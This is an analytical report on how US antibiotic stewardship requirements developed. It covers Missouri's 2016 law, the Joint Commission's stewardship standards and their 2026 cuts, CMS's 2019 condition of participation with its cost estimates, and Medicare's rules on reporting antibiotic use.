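Relias Media's *Presidential order pushes CMS to make antibiotic stewardship programs the law of the land* predicted that other states would follow California's second law. According to the Assembly committee, California was still the only state with a stewardship law in June 2015, nearly nine years after SB 739. Missouri passed a bill a year later that also covered telehealth. Three House members and no senators voted against it (LegiScan, *MO SB579*, 2016).

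The Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 579* (2016) gave hospitals until 28 August 2017 to set up an antimicrobial stewardship programme in consultation with their medical staff. It exempted mental health facilities but included outpatient surgery centres. The stated purpose was "evaluating the judicious use of antimicrobials", almost word for word the phrase from California's first law. Missouri did not adopt the parts of California's second law that made compliance easier to check, so its hospitals needed no committee, supervising physician or trained pharmacist.

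Missouri improved on the old phrase in two ways. It required programmes, at a minimum, to evaluate whether patients received the appropriate drug, at the appropriate dose and time, for the appropriate duration. It also required hospitals to make the programme and its results available to state inspectors, whereas California's SB 1311 required only that the results go to the hospital's own committees.

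The penalty was also much heavier. A provider that "continually and substantially" failed to comply with the section could lose all state money and its place in every state-administered programme. These presumably include Medicaid, so the penalty would be ruinous for most hospitals and is therefore a sanction for extreme cases. The law gave hospitals a right of appeal. A related provision in the Missouri General Assembly's *2017 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2017) entitles the health department to any information a hospital holds on its treatment of infections and provides for suspending state payments if the hospital refuses. As in California, the state has these powers, but the statutes are not evidence of how often it has used them.

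Missouri's most original step was to combine the programme with a duty to report data. Hospitals would have to send figures on antibiotic use or resistance to CDC through NHSN, and let CDC share each hospital's figures with the state. The public would not see them unless the department judged it necessary to release some information in a public health emergency. The state could then have compared a hospital's claims about its programme with its doctors' prescribing, which neither California law made possible.

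Missouri's legislature made the start of reporting depend on federal action. Under the 2016 act, reporting would begin once certain federal rules on electronic health records took effect. The law, as reprinted in the Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1527* (2026), now says that reporting begins when CMS adopts a condition of participation requiring hospitals to report antibiotic use or resistance electronically.

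Since 2024 Medicare has instead tied reporting to payment, so a hospital that does not report can lose money without breaching any condition of participation. On a literal reading, Missouri's own mandate therefore still seems not to have taken effect, and hospitals there report because of Medicare's payment rule or by choice. The legislature probably wanted to spare hospitals from building separate state and federal reporting systems, but its approach left CMS to decide when, and whether, the state's rule would apply.

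Missouri has also moved closer to federal rules on hospital licensing. Since July 2018, a hospital that meets Medicare's conditions has automatically met the state's licensing standards, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. The stewardship duty is in a different chapter, so this provision may not cover it.

### State laws and the federal requirement

President Obama signed an executive order on antibiotic resistance in September 2014, the same month that California enacted SB 1311. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the order required three federal departments, including the one that contains CMS, to review their rules on hospital stewardship and propose new ones in line with the country's best practices, "including those defined by the CDC". The summary mentions no state law as a model. The White House plan of March 2015 also based its goal on CDC's Core Elements.

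Federal officials must have known about California, since CDC was paying for some of its stewardship work and Trivedi and Rosenberg had publicly recommended a national law. California therefore probably had some influence on federal policy, but most of the documented borrowing was by states from the federal government. California adopted federal guidelines as its standard in 2014, and Missouri relied on CDC's reporting system and CMS's timetable.

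California's experience could have helped anyone drafting a national rule. Its first law had shown that a duty to have a "process" was too vague to inspect, and its second set requirements that an inspector could check. The 2010 survey had found working programmes in community hospitals, which made it harder to argue that only teaching hospitals could run them. The states provided much less evidence on whether a legal duty improves prescribing, because California had not required hospitals to report their overall antibiotic use and Missouri had postponed its reporting rule until the federal government acted.

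## The Joint Commission's accreditation standard

The Joint Commission's first antibiotic stewardship standard took effect on 1 January 2017 at the 4,023 hospitals and 366 critical access hospitals it accredited, according to slides it showed at a federal advisory meeting later that year. The standard meant that a private accreditor now required stewardship in most of the country, as California already did by law for its own hospitals. Medicare's own stewardship condition came into force more than three years later.

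The standard did not cover many of the hospitals that most needed it. It did not apply to about three-quarters of the country's roughly 1,300 critical access hospitals, and in 2014 only 18% of critical access hospitals had reported a full programme. A hospital could also avoid the standard by choosing a state survey, which did not yet require a programme.

### Moving ahead of a federal rule

In June 2015 the Joint Commission joined more than 150 organisations at a White House forum on antibiotic stewardship. It consulted hospitals on a draft standard that November and December, and discussed the plan with CMS, CDC and SHEA. The Joint Commission's *Approved* (2016), the newsletter article announcing the standard, reported significant support for applying it to hospitals and nursing homes. The standard took effect 19 months after the forum, whereas California had taken eight years to get from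 its first stewardship law to one with requirements an inspector could check.

According to the same article, however, CMS was developing a condition of participation on stewardship, and the new standard was in line with those plans. A hospital manager who read the article would have expected the federal government to require a programme soon anyway.

### The eight elements of the 2017 standard

The standard's number was MM.09.01.01, with MM standing for medication management. It required a stewardship programme "based on current scientific literature" and set out eight "elements of performance", the individual requirements that a surveyor checks:

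1. **Leadership priority.** Leaders make stewardship a priority for the organisation. A budget or strategic plan could show this.
2. **Staff education.** The hospital teaches everyone who orders, dispenses, gives or monitors antimicrobials about resistance and stewardship, when they join and periodically afterwards.
3. **Patient education.** The hospital teaches patients, and their families where necessary, about appropriate use.
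4. **Team.** The programme has an infectious disease physician, an infection preventionist, a pharmacist and a practitioner, "when available in the setting". Part-time staff, consultants and telehealth staff count.
5. **Core elements.** The programme includes all seven of CDC's Core Elements.
6. **Protocols.** The programme uses protocols that the hospital has approved, such as a plan for switching patients from drip to tablet.
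7. **Data.** The hospital collects, analyses and reports data on the programme.
8. **Action on data.** The hospital acts on the opportunities for improvement that it finds.

The standard's fifth element made the largest change by requiring hospitals to have all seven parts of CDC's list, which CDC had offered as guidance they could adapt. Some of the parts became easier to meet, though. CDC's tracking element called for monitoring of prescribing and resistance, while the Joint Commission asked hospitals to monitor the stewardship programme and said this "may include" information on prescribing and resistance. The standard's seventh element likewise gave prescribing patterns only as an example of what to analyse.

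The Joint Commission (2017) confirmed in an FAQ that the standard's examples, including preauthorisation and the 48-hour time-out, were not requirements. On a plain reading, a hospital could therefore satisfy all eight elements without using preauthorisation or audit and feedback, and without measuring how much antibiotic its doctors prescribed.

The phrase "when available in the setting" let small hospitals comply with the standard without an infectious disease physician. The standard probably could not have applied to 4,389 hospitals at once if it had required specialists whom many of them could not find.

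### What the 2023 revision added

Twelve new and revised elements replaced the original eight in January 2023. Cordero (2022), a project director at the Joint Commission, wrote that they aligned with federal regulations and with the recommendations of scientific and professional organisations. CMS's condition was in force by then, and several of the elements closely followed it. For example, the hospital's governing body now had to appoint a qualified physician or pharmacist, or both, to lead the programme.

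Other elements were more specific than the federal text, and four of these dealt directly with prescribing:

- The programme had to measure antibiotic use in days of therapy, adjusted for the number of days patients spent in hospital, or report its use to NHSN.
- It had to use preauthorisation, audit and feedback, or both.
- It had to put into practice at least two evidence-based guidelines for common reasons to prescribe, such as pneumonia or urinary infection.
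- It had to check whether prescribers followed at least one of those guidelines, including the choice of drug and length of treatment where these applied.

Suppose a hospital adopts a guideline that recommends five days of treatment for most patients with pneumonia. Under the last of these requirements, a pharmacist might read a sample of 50 records and find that 30 patients received more than seven days. The hospital would know that its guideline had little effect. The standard allowed the hospital to measure adherence by department or by individual prescriber. It set no target for adherence or total antibiotic use, so a hospital with poor results could still comply if it measured them and acted on what it found.

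### What a surveyor looks at

Joint Commission surveyors visit a hospital about every three years. Under the 2017 standard, they raised stewardship at a meeting with the hospital's leaders, who had to be ready to explain how they had made it a priority. Surveyors could ask for strategic plans, budgets and plans for improving performance. The hospital also needed a document showing how it addressed each of the seven Core Elements, according to *Joint Commission Antibiotic Stewardship Standard*, which reprinted the accreditor's answers to hospitals.

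Surveyors also examine care directly through "tracers", in which a surveyor follows one patient's treatment through the record and the departments involved, and questions staff. If the patient had pneumonia, the surveyor might ask who reviewed the antibiotic once the culture result arrived. A separate session with pharmacy staff and leaders covers medication safety. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025), a webinar on the medication chapter, adds that surveyors now have an evaluation tool for antibiotic stewardship, and that hospitals receive the same survey guide as the surveyors.

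A hospital can prepare thoroughly for most of this because it knows the questions in advance and writes many of the documents used as evidence. Tracers are harder to prepare for because the hospital does not know which patients the surveyor will choose, but they cover only a few patients.

When a surveyor finds a fault, the hospital receives a "requirement for improvement". The surveyor rates the fault by how widespread it is and how likely it is to harm someone. The hospital then normally has 60 days to show that it has corrected the problem. Under the Joint Commission's rules on submitting data, a hospital that repeatedly misses deadlines must undergo a follow-up survey, and its accreditation decision may change if it still fails. A hospital that lacked a stewardship training record, for example, would most likely write one and face no further action.

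### How often surveyors cited hospitals

Few public figures exist on stewardship citations, but the medication webinar gives an upper limit. It lists the five medication requirements that surveyors cited most often between May 2024 and May 2025. None concerns stewardship, so no stewardship requirement was cited more often than the fifth on the list. At hospitals, the most cited requirement was giving drugs as ordered, with 720 findings, and the fifth was storing drugs as the manufacturer recommends, with 167. At critical access hospitals, the fifth had only five findings.

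Each stewardship element can therefore have produced at most 167 findings at hospitals in those 13 months. If the Joint Commission still accredited about 4,000 hospitals and surveyed each every three years, that would be at most 12% of surveys. The share of hospitals with any stewardship finding could have been higher, because the limit applies to each of the twelve elements separately.

A low count could mean that nearly all hospitals had good programmes, or that surveyors rarely looked past the documents. Surveyors can see the faults that topped the list in a cupboard or a patient's chart, such as an expired drug or a dose that does not match the order. Judging whether a team's advice has improved prescribing takes more time and expertise, so the second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap.

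### Why accreditors follow federal rules

The Joint Commission maintains a "crosswalk", a table that matches each federal condition to its own elements, to keep its power to offer deemed status. CMS reviews the standards when the Joint Commission applies to renew its approval. After one such review of its programme for critical access hospitals, the Joint Commission changed several elements and then made similar changes for other hospitals from January 2024 (*Revisions to hospital requirements to align with recent critical access hospital changes*).

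The Joint Commission has a commercial reason to be careful about adding requirements beyond the federal minimum, since hospitals pay for accreditation and can get it elsewhere. It has also removed requirements, cutting 70% of its elements for infection control while bringing them closer to federal rules, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission chops 70% of performance elements for infection control accreditation*.

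### What remains in the 2026 manual

The Joint Commission extended the same approach to its whole hospital manual in 2026, under the name Accreditation 360. It removed 714 requirements, according to AONL's *Joint Commission streamlines accreditation process* (2025), which drew on the official news release. A trade magazine reported a slightly larger cut, from 1,551 to 774. Jonathan Perlin, the chief executive, told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Joint Commission cuts standards by 50% in sweeping overhaul*, that reviewers had asked whether each requirement was redundant or obsolete and whether the evidence for it was compelling. They also dropped requirements that had some use but took disproportionate effort.

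The Joint Commission (2025) adopted the regulations' own language for requirements linked to a Medicare condition. It moved most requirements that went further than the regulations into a new chapter, the National Performance Goals. Hospitals can now see which duties come from the government and which come from the accreditor.

Stewardship survived the overhaul, with nine requirements where there had been twelve. Seven are in a new standard, MM.18.01.01, mostly in federal wording. The other two are in the National Performance Goals as NPG.14.06.01. The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) traces what became of each element:

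| 2023 requirement | 2026 manual |
|---|---|
| Provide money for the programme's staff and computing | New wording: the programme reflects the scope and complexity of the hospital's services |
| Governing body appoints a qualified leader | Same duty |
| Leader runs and documents the programme, works with other departments and trains staff | Same duty |
| A multidisciplinary committee oversees the programme | Same duty, now a National Performance Goal |
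| Departments coordinate their work on antibiotics | Same duty, and the governing body ensures that the hospital addresses problems the programme finds |
| Document evidence-based use in every department | Same duty |
| Measure use in days of therapy or report it to NHSN | Same duty, now a National Performance Goal |
| Use preauthorisation, audit and feedback, or both | No separate requirement |
| Put at least two guidelines into practice | New wording: the programme follows national guidelines and best practices |
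| Check whether prescribers follow at least one guideline | No separate requirement |
| Report data to leaders and prescribers | New wording: the governing body ensures that systems track antibiotic activities |
| Act on opportunities for improvement | No separate requirement |

The three elements that disappeared may not be entirely gone. The Joint Commission gave them all the same label, which it uses both for requirements replaced by a more direct one and for requirements moved into the surveyors' guidance. A surveyor could also still object to a hospital that used neither preauthorisation nor audit and feedback, because the programme must follow national guidelines and the societies' 2016 guideline strongly recommends using at least one of them. But the surveyor would now have to rely on that general duty instead of the specific one in the 2025 manual.

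Losing the funding requirement could matter as much. A stewardship pharmacist could previously show the finance director a line in the accreditation manual about money for staff. The replacement requires a programme that suits the hospital's size and services, which makes the programme's budget easier to dispute.

The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) keeps the measurement requirement intact. Hospitals must document that the programme analyses days of therapy or reports antibiotic use to NHSN. In November 2025, however, the Joint Commission told hospitals that they would not need to take part in its NHSN group in 2026, though it would consider the data for future requirements.

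### Would accreditors have dropped stewardship without CMS?

Brad Spellberg, chief medical officer of a large public hospital in Los Angeles, expected little immediate change from the final rule CMS issued in September 2019, because the Joint Commission already required stewardship programmes. He still thought the rule was important because without it, he told ContagionLive, the Joint Commission and other accreditors "would likely have revoked their standards" on stewardship (*New Medicare Rules Regarding Stewardship Add Little to Resistance Fight*, 2019).

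The 2026 overhaul gives this claim some support, since the Joint Commission was willing to delete nearly half of its manual to reduce the burden on hospitals. But the details of the stewardship standard are evidence against it. The Joint Commission had linked ten of the twelve elements in the 2023 version to a Medicare condition. The other two were the committee and the measurement of antibiotic use. If the Joint Commission kept only what CMS obliged it to keep, it should have dropped these two first, yet it kept both. In a webinar on the new goals, it explained that staff felt they were "important to keep".

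The Joint Commission also extended stewardship to outpatient care, with a standard that took effect in 2020. It described this as a continuation of its work in hospitals and nursing homes. It presumably wrote most of the standard before CMS issued the hospital rule, which in any case does not cover independent clinics.

This evidence cannot show what would have happened without CMS, because a federal rule has been in force or in preparation for as long as the hospital standard has existed. On balance, Spellberg's prediction looks too strong. Without a federal condition, all twelve elements would have had to pass the tests Perlin described, and a shorter standard with a committee and a measure of antibiotic use seems more likely than no standard at all. That shorter standard would have been easier to cut again at the next review.

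The federal rule made stewardship programmes harder to abolish, but it also gave the Joint Commission a reason to be less specific about what they do, an effect Spellberg did not mention. The Joint Commission had linked all three of the elements that disappeared to Medicare conditions. They set out in some detail how hospitals should meet a general federal duty, and they became expendable once the Joint Commission decided to use CMS's own words.

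In the same interview, Spellberg complained that a "check-box response" would not make stewardship effective and called for measures of performance. The 2023 revision had moved towards this by requiring hospitals to find out whether their doctors followed a guideline, but this is one of the three elements that no longer appear as separate requirements.

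## Medicare's condition of participation

In March 2014, after 17 years of publishing guidelines, IDSA and SHEA asked CMS to make stewardship compulsory. They argued in a letter that programmes either saved money or paid for themselves through lower drug spending, and that patients did better. CMS later quoted the letter in its proposed rule (reproduced in Justia, 2016).

President Obama's executive order of September 2014 added pressure from the White House, and the National Action Plan of March 2015 set 2020 as the date for having programmes in place. CMS first added stewardship questions to its hospital surveys for information only, so surveyors could not cite a hospital for lacking a programme.

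CMS (2016) announced its proposal on 13 June 2016 as part of a wider revision of the hospital conditions. The agency relied heavily on CDC's 2014 prescribing data, including an estimate that a 30% cut in the riskiest broad-spectrum antibiotics could reduce *C. difficile* infections by 26%. It also noted that the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care organisations, had listed stewardship among the five best ways for hospitals to use medical resources better. In *Implementing Antibiotic Stewardship Programs to Improve Antibiotic Use*, Talkington and Hyun (2016) told CMS on behalf of the Pew Charitable Trusts that the rule would bring the 2020 goal much closer.

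CMS then took more than three years to finalise the rule. SHEA and APIC, the association for infection control professionals, jointly asked it to adopt the proposal. Federal law normally allows three years between a proposed Medicare rule and the final one. CMS published a notice continuing the proposal on 11 June 2019, five days before that period ended.

CMS published the requirement on 30 September 2019 in *Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency, and Burden Reduction*. This document combined three proposals, and much of it removed duties from hospitals and other providers. An executive order of January 2017 had required agencies to offset the cost of significant new regulations by eliminating existing ones. CMS classed the package as deregulatory and estimated that it would save $647 million a year. It did not explain why it had combined the proposals, but a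 new duty was probably easier to issue in a package that saved money overall. CMS kept stewardship but dropped some other parts of the 2016 proposal, such as new rules on the content of medical records, because of the burden on hospitals. Hospitals had until 30 March 2020 to comply, a deadline that fell in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The clauses and how surveyors check them

The requirement is in section 482.42 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR 482.42). CMS added stewardship to a condition on infection control from 1986. Paragraph (b) describes the programme, and paragraph (c) lists what the hospital's governing body (its board) and the programme's leader must do. Critical access hospitals have a parallel condition, 42 CFR 485.640.

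More than two years after the compliance date, CMS sent state survey agencies its *Infection Prevention and Control and Antibiotic Stewardship Program Interpretive Guidance Update* (2022), which explains how to inspect for these duties.

| Clause | What the hospital must show | What the surveyor checks |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | The governing body has appointed one or more qualified leaders, on the recommendation of medical and pharmacy leaders | Who made the appointment, the staff's qualifications, and how the hospital decided what resources the programme needs |
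| (b)(2)(i) | Infection control, quality improvement, doctors, nurses and pharmacists coordinate their work | Policies that set out a process for this |
| (b)(2)(ii) | The programme documents evidence-based use of antibiotics in every department | Whether antibiotic use matches the programme's own recommendations |
| (b)(2)(iii) | The programme documents any improvements in proper antibiotic use | Records of improvements |
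| (b)(3) | The programme follows nationally recognised guidelines and best practices | Evidence that the hospital has put recognised standards into practice |
| (b)(4) | The programme suits the scope and complexity of the hospital's services | Whether the programme's design fits the hospital |
| (c)(1)(i) | The governing body ensures that systems track antibiotic use activities | Minutes of the governing body, and whether staff follow the tracking policies |
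| (c)(1)(ii) | The governing body ensures that the hospital deals with problems the programme finds | Whether leaders hear about problems and make sure that corrections work |
| (c)(3) | The leader runs and documents the programme, works with other departments and trains staff | Whether the leader does each of these things |

Paragraph (c)(2) covers infection control only. Paragraph (d) lets a group of hospitals under one governing body run a single programme if it takes account of each hospital's patients and services. Each hospital must still have a qualified person on site to carry out the group's policies.

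Paragraph (b) is one "standard" within the condition. Medicare treats failing a standard as less serious than failing a whole condition, so a hospital with a flawed programme would normally have to submit a plan of correction but keep its Medicare payments.

The clauses do not mention preauthorisation, audit and feedback, or days of therapy, or require hospitals to send data to anyone. Talkington and Hyun had asked CMS to describe the support a board should give, such as protected staff time, money and help with data analysis, but the final text contains no such list. CMS told surveyors that it does not specify the number of stewardship staff or their hours, but that resources must be adequate for the work.

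### The preamble and the regulation disagree

The American Hospital Association (2016) supported compulsory stewardship but objected to having a hospital's governing body appoint the programme's leader. It accepted that the governing body was ultimately responsible for the quality of care but thought each one should decide how closely to involve itself in hiring. It suggested that the selection process simply give staff a "meaningful opportunity for input".

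CMS accepted this. In the preamble, the explanatory part of the final rule, it said it had changed the clause to allow more flexibility, and it adopted the association's phrase. Anyone who read only the preamble would conclude that CMS had dropped direct appointment by the governing body.

The regulation, printed later in the same document, still requires the governing body to make the appointment. This looks like a drafting mistake. The preamble also contradicts itself, because CMS announces that it has revised the original clause and then, a few pages later, adopts it unchanged for critical access hospitals. Where a preamble and a regulation conflict, hospitals have to follow the regulation.

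CMS does not seem to have corrected the text. The wording was the same in July 2021, and according to eCFR's *Infection prevention and control and antibiotic stewardship programs*, the only amendments between 2019 and then concerned reports on Covid-19 and other respiratory illnesses. FindLaw's copy, current to 2 January 2025, has the same wording throughout paragraphs (b) and (c). The Joint Commission's 2026 manual, which uses the federal language, still requires the governing body to appoint the leader, so CMS had probably not changed the clause when the Joint Commission prepared the manual in 2025.

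If this was a mistake, it may have helped stewardship programmes. CMS had wanted the board to appoint programme leaders so that their authority would come from the top of the hospital. A pharmacist appointed by the board is in a stronger position to question a senior surgeon's prescription than one chosen by a department head.

### From demonstrating improvement to documenting it

The 2016 proposal would have required each programme to "demonstrate improvements, including sustained improvements, in proper antibiotic use", for example, through reductions in *C. difficile* infection and antibiotic resistance in all departments. This requirement was the only part of the proposal that came close to judging hospitals by results.

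The American Hospital Association objected that a hospital does not control its own resistance rate, because patients arrive from nursing homes and other hospitals already carrying resistant bacteria, and unaffiliated local doctors also prescribe antibiotics. It added that progress can take longer to appear than the time between surveys, and that a duty to keep improving would become harder to meet as a hospital's prescribing got better. The association also called it "unorthodox" for a condition of participation to demand a particular outcome, since conditions normally require policies and procedures. CMS had not said how surveyors would judge improvement, and the association wanted a public discussion of that before any rule took effect.

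CMS agreed that resistance should not be the sole test of a programme. Its proposal had offered resistance only as one of two examples, so deleting that example would have met the objection. CMS removed both examples and replaced "demonstrate improvements" with "documents any improvements". It explained that hospitals could now record whatever kind of improvement they had made.

Read literally, a requirement to document "any" improvements allows a hospital to comply without having made any, whereas that hospital could fail a requirement to demonstrate improvement. The association had proposed a stricter requirement, that hospitals demonstrate proper antibiotic use in line with national guidelines and their own policies. A hospital with poor prescribing could have failed it.

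The objection about resistance was sound, because a hospital near several nursing homes could prescribe carefully and still see its resistance rate rise. The objection applies less well to *C. difficile*, which responds more directly to a hospital's own antibiotic use, although patients also bring it in from outside. CMS based much of its estimate of the rule's benefits on preventing *C. difficile* infections, yet it removed the only mention of them from the stewardship clauses.

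Surveyors may not have noticed the change. In its 2022 guidance, CMS still prints the clause with the examples of *C. difficile* and resistance, as though they were part of the regulation, and tells surveyors to expect hospitals to reduce patients' risk of resistant infections. A hospital cited on that basis could point to the regulation's actual text if it noticed the difference.

### Why CMS named no guideline

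The regulation requires programmes to follow "nationally recognized guidelines" without naming any. According to Justia's copy of the proposal, CMS left them unnamed so that hospitals could choose guidelines that suited them and adopt new versions as medicine changed. CMS also worried that hospitals would have to collect different data, or solve the same problem in different ways, for several authorities.

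In another part of the 2019 package, CMS instead named an exact document. It required certain dialysis clinics to follow the 2012 edition of a national fire code in place of the 2000 edition, and it would have to publish another notice in the Federal Register to adopt a later one. If CMS had named the 2014 Core Elements in the same way, hospitals could have remained bound to that version after CDC revised it in 2019.

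This flexibility leaves a surveyor with little to enforce. A hospital that used neither preauthorisation nor audit and feedback would not meet the societies' guideline but could say it followed CDC's.

In its guidance, CMS tells surveyors to verify that the programme includes the "core elements of best practices" and then lists CDC's seven. However, it says that these "may" be included, so the guidance strongly suggests CDC's template without requiring it.

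A few commenters feared that the requirement would dictate how doctors treated conditions such as Lyme disease. Some objected to the proposal's references to the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA). The society's separate guideline on Lyme disease advises against the long courses of antibiotics that some patients with lasting symptoms want, and those patients did not want Medicare to enforce it.

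CMS replied that it had referred to IDSA's guidance on running a stewardship programme, not IDSA's guidelines on treating particular infections. Hospitals were also free to choose guidance from elsewhere. This answered the legal question but probably not the practical one. A hospital must document that every department uses antibiotics according to evidence, and its stewardship team decides which evidence counts. If the team adopted IDSA's advice on Lyme disease, a patient there could still find it hard to get a long course of antibiotics. That would be the hospital's decision, since Medicare only requires it to have a team that makes such decisions.

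### Small hospitals

Nearly all the comments about the difficulty of complying concerned small and rural hospitals. Many critical access hospitals do not have a pharmacist available at all times. The American Hospital Association asked that critical access hospitals be given at least a year to comply and be allowed to use outside experts through telemedicine or a larger hospital group. Talkington and Hyun strongly supported the rule but also wanted surveyors to take account of these hospitals' limited resources.

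CMS gave every hospital six months from publication to comply, although the association had wanted a year for the smallest. It conceded more on staffing, allowing programme leaders to qualify through training or experience, without a specialist's credentials. One commenter wanted CMS to require a medical or pharmacy degree, but CMS let hospitals decide on qualifications and urged them to consider CDC's advice that a physician and a pharmacist lead together.

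Another commenter asked whether one person could run both stewardship and infection control. CMS was reluctant, because infection control staff are mostly nurses who do not prescribe antibiotics, and the two programmes use different methods. It had considered combining the two posts to save money but decided that this might make the programmes less effective. Still, it confirmed that the regulation does not prohibit a properly trained person from leading both. Whether a 20-bed hospital could afford to meet the requirement might depend on having one person do both jobs.

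For practical help, CMS referred small hospitals to a guide CDC published for them in 2017, to neighbouring hospitals and health departments, and to a federally supported assistance scheme for rural hospitals in each state. It offered them no money for stewardship staff.

### What CMS expected the rule to cost and save

CMS's cost estimate depended first on how many hospitals would have to change. In 2017, almost 82% of hospitals and about 58% of critical access hospitals reported to CDC that they had all seven Core Elements. CMS attributed most of the recent growth in these shares to accreditors' standards. It projected that they would reach 90% and 63% in 2018 and then level off, and it counted costs and savings only for the hospitals that would still lack some of the elements.

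| CMS's annual estimates | Hospitals | Critical access hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Number in Medicare or Medicaid | 4,823 | 1,353 |
| Number needing a new programme | 482 | 501 |
| Staff per programme | 1 full-time pharmacist, 0.4 of a physician | 0.45 of a pharmacist, 0.19 of a physician |
| Staff cost per programme | $386,800 | $177,880 |
| Drug savings per programme | $258,000 | $53,750 |
| Total staff cost | $186 million | $89 million |
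| Total drug savings | $124 million | $27 million |
| Savings from fewer *C. difficile* infections | $85 million | $89 million |
| Net saving | $23 million | $27 million |

CMS initially estimated much lower staff costs. In 2016 it assumed that an average hospital of 124 beds would need a quarter of a pharmacist's time, a tenth of a physician's and a little of a data analyst's. At the wages in the final rule, that would have cost about $105,600 a year. After commenters complained that it had underestimated the work, CMS used newer research on staffing and more than tripled the figure. However, the regulation does not set staff hours, so many programmes could cost less than CMS assumed and also achieve less.

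CMS based its estimate of drug savings on one 120-bed community hospital, which spent $177,000 less on drugs in 2000 than in 1999 after starting a programme. CMS adjusted this figure for inflation and applied it to all 482 hospitals, then scaled it down by number of beds for critical access hospitals. A single hospital with a successful programme is a poor guide to hospitals that start one only because Medicare requires it. CMS asked the public how much costs might exceed savings in such hospitals, but received no estimates.

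Even with that generous figure, drug savings cover only about two-thirds of staff costs at an ordinary hospital and less than a third at a critical access hospital. This undermines the societies' 2014 argument that lower drug spending would at least pay for the programmes. The rule saves money overall only because it prevents infections, and CMS could not say how much of that saving would go to hospitals rather than to patients and insurers. A finance director could therefore reasonably expect to lose money on a programme that benefited the health system.

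CMS estimated the infections prevented using a 2019 CDC analysis by R. Douglas Scott and colleagues, which modelled the effect of a national stewardship requirement on *C. difficile*. Programmes that were 10% to 50% effective would prevent between about 200,000 and 1.1 million hospital cases over five years. CMS used the midpoint, 30%, at which programmes would prevent 546,000 cases and another 117,000 recurrences. It valued each case at $7,133 and each recurrence at $13,240.

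The result is sensitive to that choice. If savings rise in proportion to effectiveness, the stewardship requirement breaks even at about 21% effectiveness. At 10%, it would cost roughly $60 million a year more than it saved.

CMS also assumed that a new programme would prevent as many infections at a critical access hospital as at an ordinary one. Its reasons included that critical access hospitals may have older patients and more room for improvement. But the assumption implies that a 25-bed hospital would prevent about 18 infections a year, which seems far too many. If CMS had divided the infections among hospitals in proportion to their beds, the saving at critical access hospitals would have fallen from $89 million to about $22 million, and their programmes would have cost considerably more than they saved.

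CMS put no monetary value on the lives that the rule might save, but Scott and colleagues did. According to CMS's summary, they estimated that stewardship could avert as many as 44,000 deaths from *C. difficile* over five years, with a benefit of up to $401 billion. That is about $9 million for each death averted, using a standard government method that values small reductions in many people's risk of dying.

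Most of the gap between the two analyses comes from this and from the choice of baseline. Scott and colleagues credited the requirement with the effects of programmes in all hospitals, because they thought nothing else would hold hospitals to account for keeping them. CMS credited it only with programmes that did not yet exist, because it thought accreditors' standards had already strengthened the market. Scott's baseline would be right if hospitals and accreditors would have abandoned stewardship altogether without the rule, which seems unlikely given how many hospitals had programmes before any federal rule. CMS's baseline leaves out any hospitals that the rule kept from cutting back. The true benefit is probably between the two estimates, and the number of programmes that exist because of the rule is probably much closer to CMS's.

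### Box-ticking and the missing measure

Spellberg's complaint about a "check-box response" concerned this rule, and he may have had cases like this hypothetical one in mind. The board of a 40-bed hospital appoints a staff pharmacist who has taken a stewardship course. The pharmacist adopts the Core Elements, writes policies, trains the nurses and doctors, and reports to the quality committee twice a year. One report records that doctors now switch more patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The hospital has evidence that it meets nearly every clause, but it could still be prescribing more antibiotics than before the programme began.

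CMS had answered a version of this complaint in the final rule. When it dropped the requirement to demonstrate improvement, it stressed that programmes must still follow national guidelines and document the evidence-based use of antibiotics. It had also promised in 2016 that its guidance for surveyors would explain how to judge whether hospitals met the programme's goals.

That guidance supports Spellberg more than CMS. Most of the checks involve policies, personnel files, minutes and training records, but one is to verify that the hospital's antibiotic use is consistent with its programme's recommendations. A surveyor could do this by pulling 20 records of patients with pneumonia and comparing the length of treatment with the hospital's own guideline. But CMS does not say how many records to read, which infections to choose or how much deviation is too much. A surveyor with a whole hospital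 to inspect has little time to work this out.

CMS had a good reason not to set a target. The only nationally endorsed measure in 2016 came from CDC's reporting system and compared hospitals' antibiotic use. As the American Hospital Association pointed out, use can rise for legitimate reasons, such as an outbreak of bacterial disease or more operations that require preventive antibiotics. CMS would have struggled to defend cutting off a hospital's Medicare payments based on a measure that could not distinguish good prescribing from bad.

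CMS could, however, have required hospitals to measure their antibiotic use without setting them a target. The clause on tracking "antibiotic use activities" is vague enough that a hospital might satisfy it by counting the team's interventions. The American Hospital Association had suggested a more definite requirement that, until a better measure existed, hospitals monitor their antibiotic use and act on opportunities to eliminate inappropriate use.

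## Payment rules: reporting antibiotic use, and the pneumonia and sepsis measures

CMS eventually used its payment rules to make hospitals measure their antibiotic use, and left the condition of participation unchanged. A final rule of August 2022 added antibiotic reporting to the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program, according to CDC's *Operational Guidance for Reporting Antimicrobial Use and Resistance (AUR) Module Data* (2023), and the duty began in calendar year 2024. CMS had set up the programme in 2011, under another name, to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. Most of the programme's other measures concern electronic prescriptions and the exchange of records. Antibiotic reporting fits in reasonably well, because NHSN accepts the data only as electronic files from the hospital's software.

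### What hospitals must send

The duty covers most acute care hospitals and critical access hospitals. CDC's *FAQs* list the types it does not cover, including psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals.

To pass, a hospital must declare that it is in "active engagement" with NHSN. A hospital new to reporting can spend a year registering, sending test files and answering CDC's requests. After that, it must send real data for at least 180 consecutive days of the year, and it can choose which days.

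In 2024 a single measure covered both antibiotic use and resistance. If a hospital had its pharmacy data ready but not its laboratory data, it had to stay at the preparatory stage for both, claim an exclusion from the whole measure, or fail the measure. CMS split the measure in two from 2025, which also gave hospitals a second preparatory year. CDC's *2026 AUR Module Updates* (2025) says hospitals still testing in 2025 must send live data in 2026 or claim an exclusion.

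Each measure has three exclusions, and a hospital needs to meet only one of them:

| Antibiotic use | Antibiotic resistance |
|---|---|
| No patients in any unit from which NHSN collects data | No patients in any unit from which NHSN collects data |
| No electronic record of the drugs that nurses give, or no electronic system for admissions and transfers | No electronic laboratory system, or no electronic system for admissions and transfers |
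| No data source with the minimum separate data fields | No data source with the minimum separate data fields |

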